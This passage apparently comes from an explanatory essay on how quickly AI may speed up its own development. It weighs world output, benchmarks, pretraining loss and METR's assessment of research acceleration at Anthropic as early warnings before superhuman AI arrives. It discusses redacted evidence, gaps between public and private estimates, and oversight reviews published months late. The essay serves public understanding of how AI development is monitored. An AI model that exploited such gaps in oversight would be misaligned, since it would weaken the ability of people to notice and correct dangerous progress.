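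The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's internal figures, so a mistake in either would move several dates together. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

The crossover model from earlier shows how sensitive the dates are to METR's estimate. In that model, human researchers alone double AI's capability once a year, and AI's contribution to research doubles whenever its capability does. METR would not be surprised if the true pace at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

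| Pace of progress, relative to the historical rate | Speed-up from AI, if it causes 80% of the acceleration | Time until capability doubles every week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 2.3 years |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 15 months |
| 3 | 2.6 | 8 months |

This calculation ignores diminishing returns and chip limits, so the real times could be much longer. But METR's uncertainty about the current pace barely affects the comparison with output. Even in the first row, capability would begin doubling weekly in early 2029. To complete a four-year doubling by then, the world economy would have to start growing almost immediately by more than a third each year.

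### Superhuman AI before the doubling

If AI surpasses top experts at nearly everything before 2028, a four-year doubling of output can't realistically come first, because output would have to grow by about 80% in 2027.

The takeoff could still be slow by Christiano's definition, which doesn't depend on when superhuman AI arrives. The later the first one-year doubling of output starts, the less output has to grow in each of the years before it. If that doubling starts in January 2031, for example, growth of 25% a year from 2028 to 2030 is enough for the takeoff to count as slow.

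Delays in building factories or adopting AI would therefore make it easier to pass the test. The sceptics may be right that physical production limits growth, and world output may double over four years in a way that passes the test, but that doubling would begin after AI had surpassed everyone. On the AI Futures Project's figures, there is a 35–65% chance, barring a deliberate slowdown, that the doubling will come too late to warn people about superhuman AI.

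### Who can see the warning

Other measures would give earlier warning than output, but fewer people can see them.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| World output | growing at about 3% a year | everyone, but the first annual figure can come 15 months after growth changes |
| Public benchmarks | faster progress on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined | everyone, once developers release their models |
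| Pretraining loss | falling at both OpenAI and Anthropic | developers, unless they publish it |
| Speed of AI research | about 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic | developers and the evaluators they admit |

Benchmarks are easy to follow but hard to interpret. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to benchmark progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The best fit was two straight lines, the second steeper than the first. A single change of slope does not show that AI is speeding up its own development, because such feedback should keep making the line steeper. Public benchmarks also don't cover models that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

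Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It would show rapid progress before a model reached customers, but it leaves out whatever the model later learns through reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data, and published Anthropic's figures a month after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's.

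The speed of research is the most relevant measure here and the one outsiders can observe least. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their computing power. By Anthropic's count, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude also helped produce the ratings behind this figure.

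METR's staff saw much more than Anthropic has published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the staff found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

Anthropic's reports show how public and private versions can differ. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was compatible with all this, but readers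 could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

The acceleration that METR measured began around October 2025, and METR published its assessment in November 2026. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in July 2027, the acceleration will have started 21 months earlier, but the public will have had only eight months' notice. Even insiders could not have recognised the acceleration at once, because establishing a trend takes months of scores and METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. World output would give no warning before July 2027.

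The earlier signals are also easier to misread. Research at Anthropic could be twice as fast for a year and then slow down as the easiest improvements run out, whereas a year of 20% world growth would be very hard to dismiss. Governments that wait for output to speed up would avoid most false alarms, but they would act too late if the AI Futures Project's dates are right. If they act on the speed of research instead, they will have to rely on disputed estimates from a few companies, and even those can arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review nearly four months after that date.
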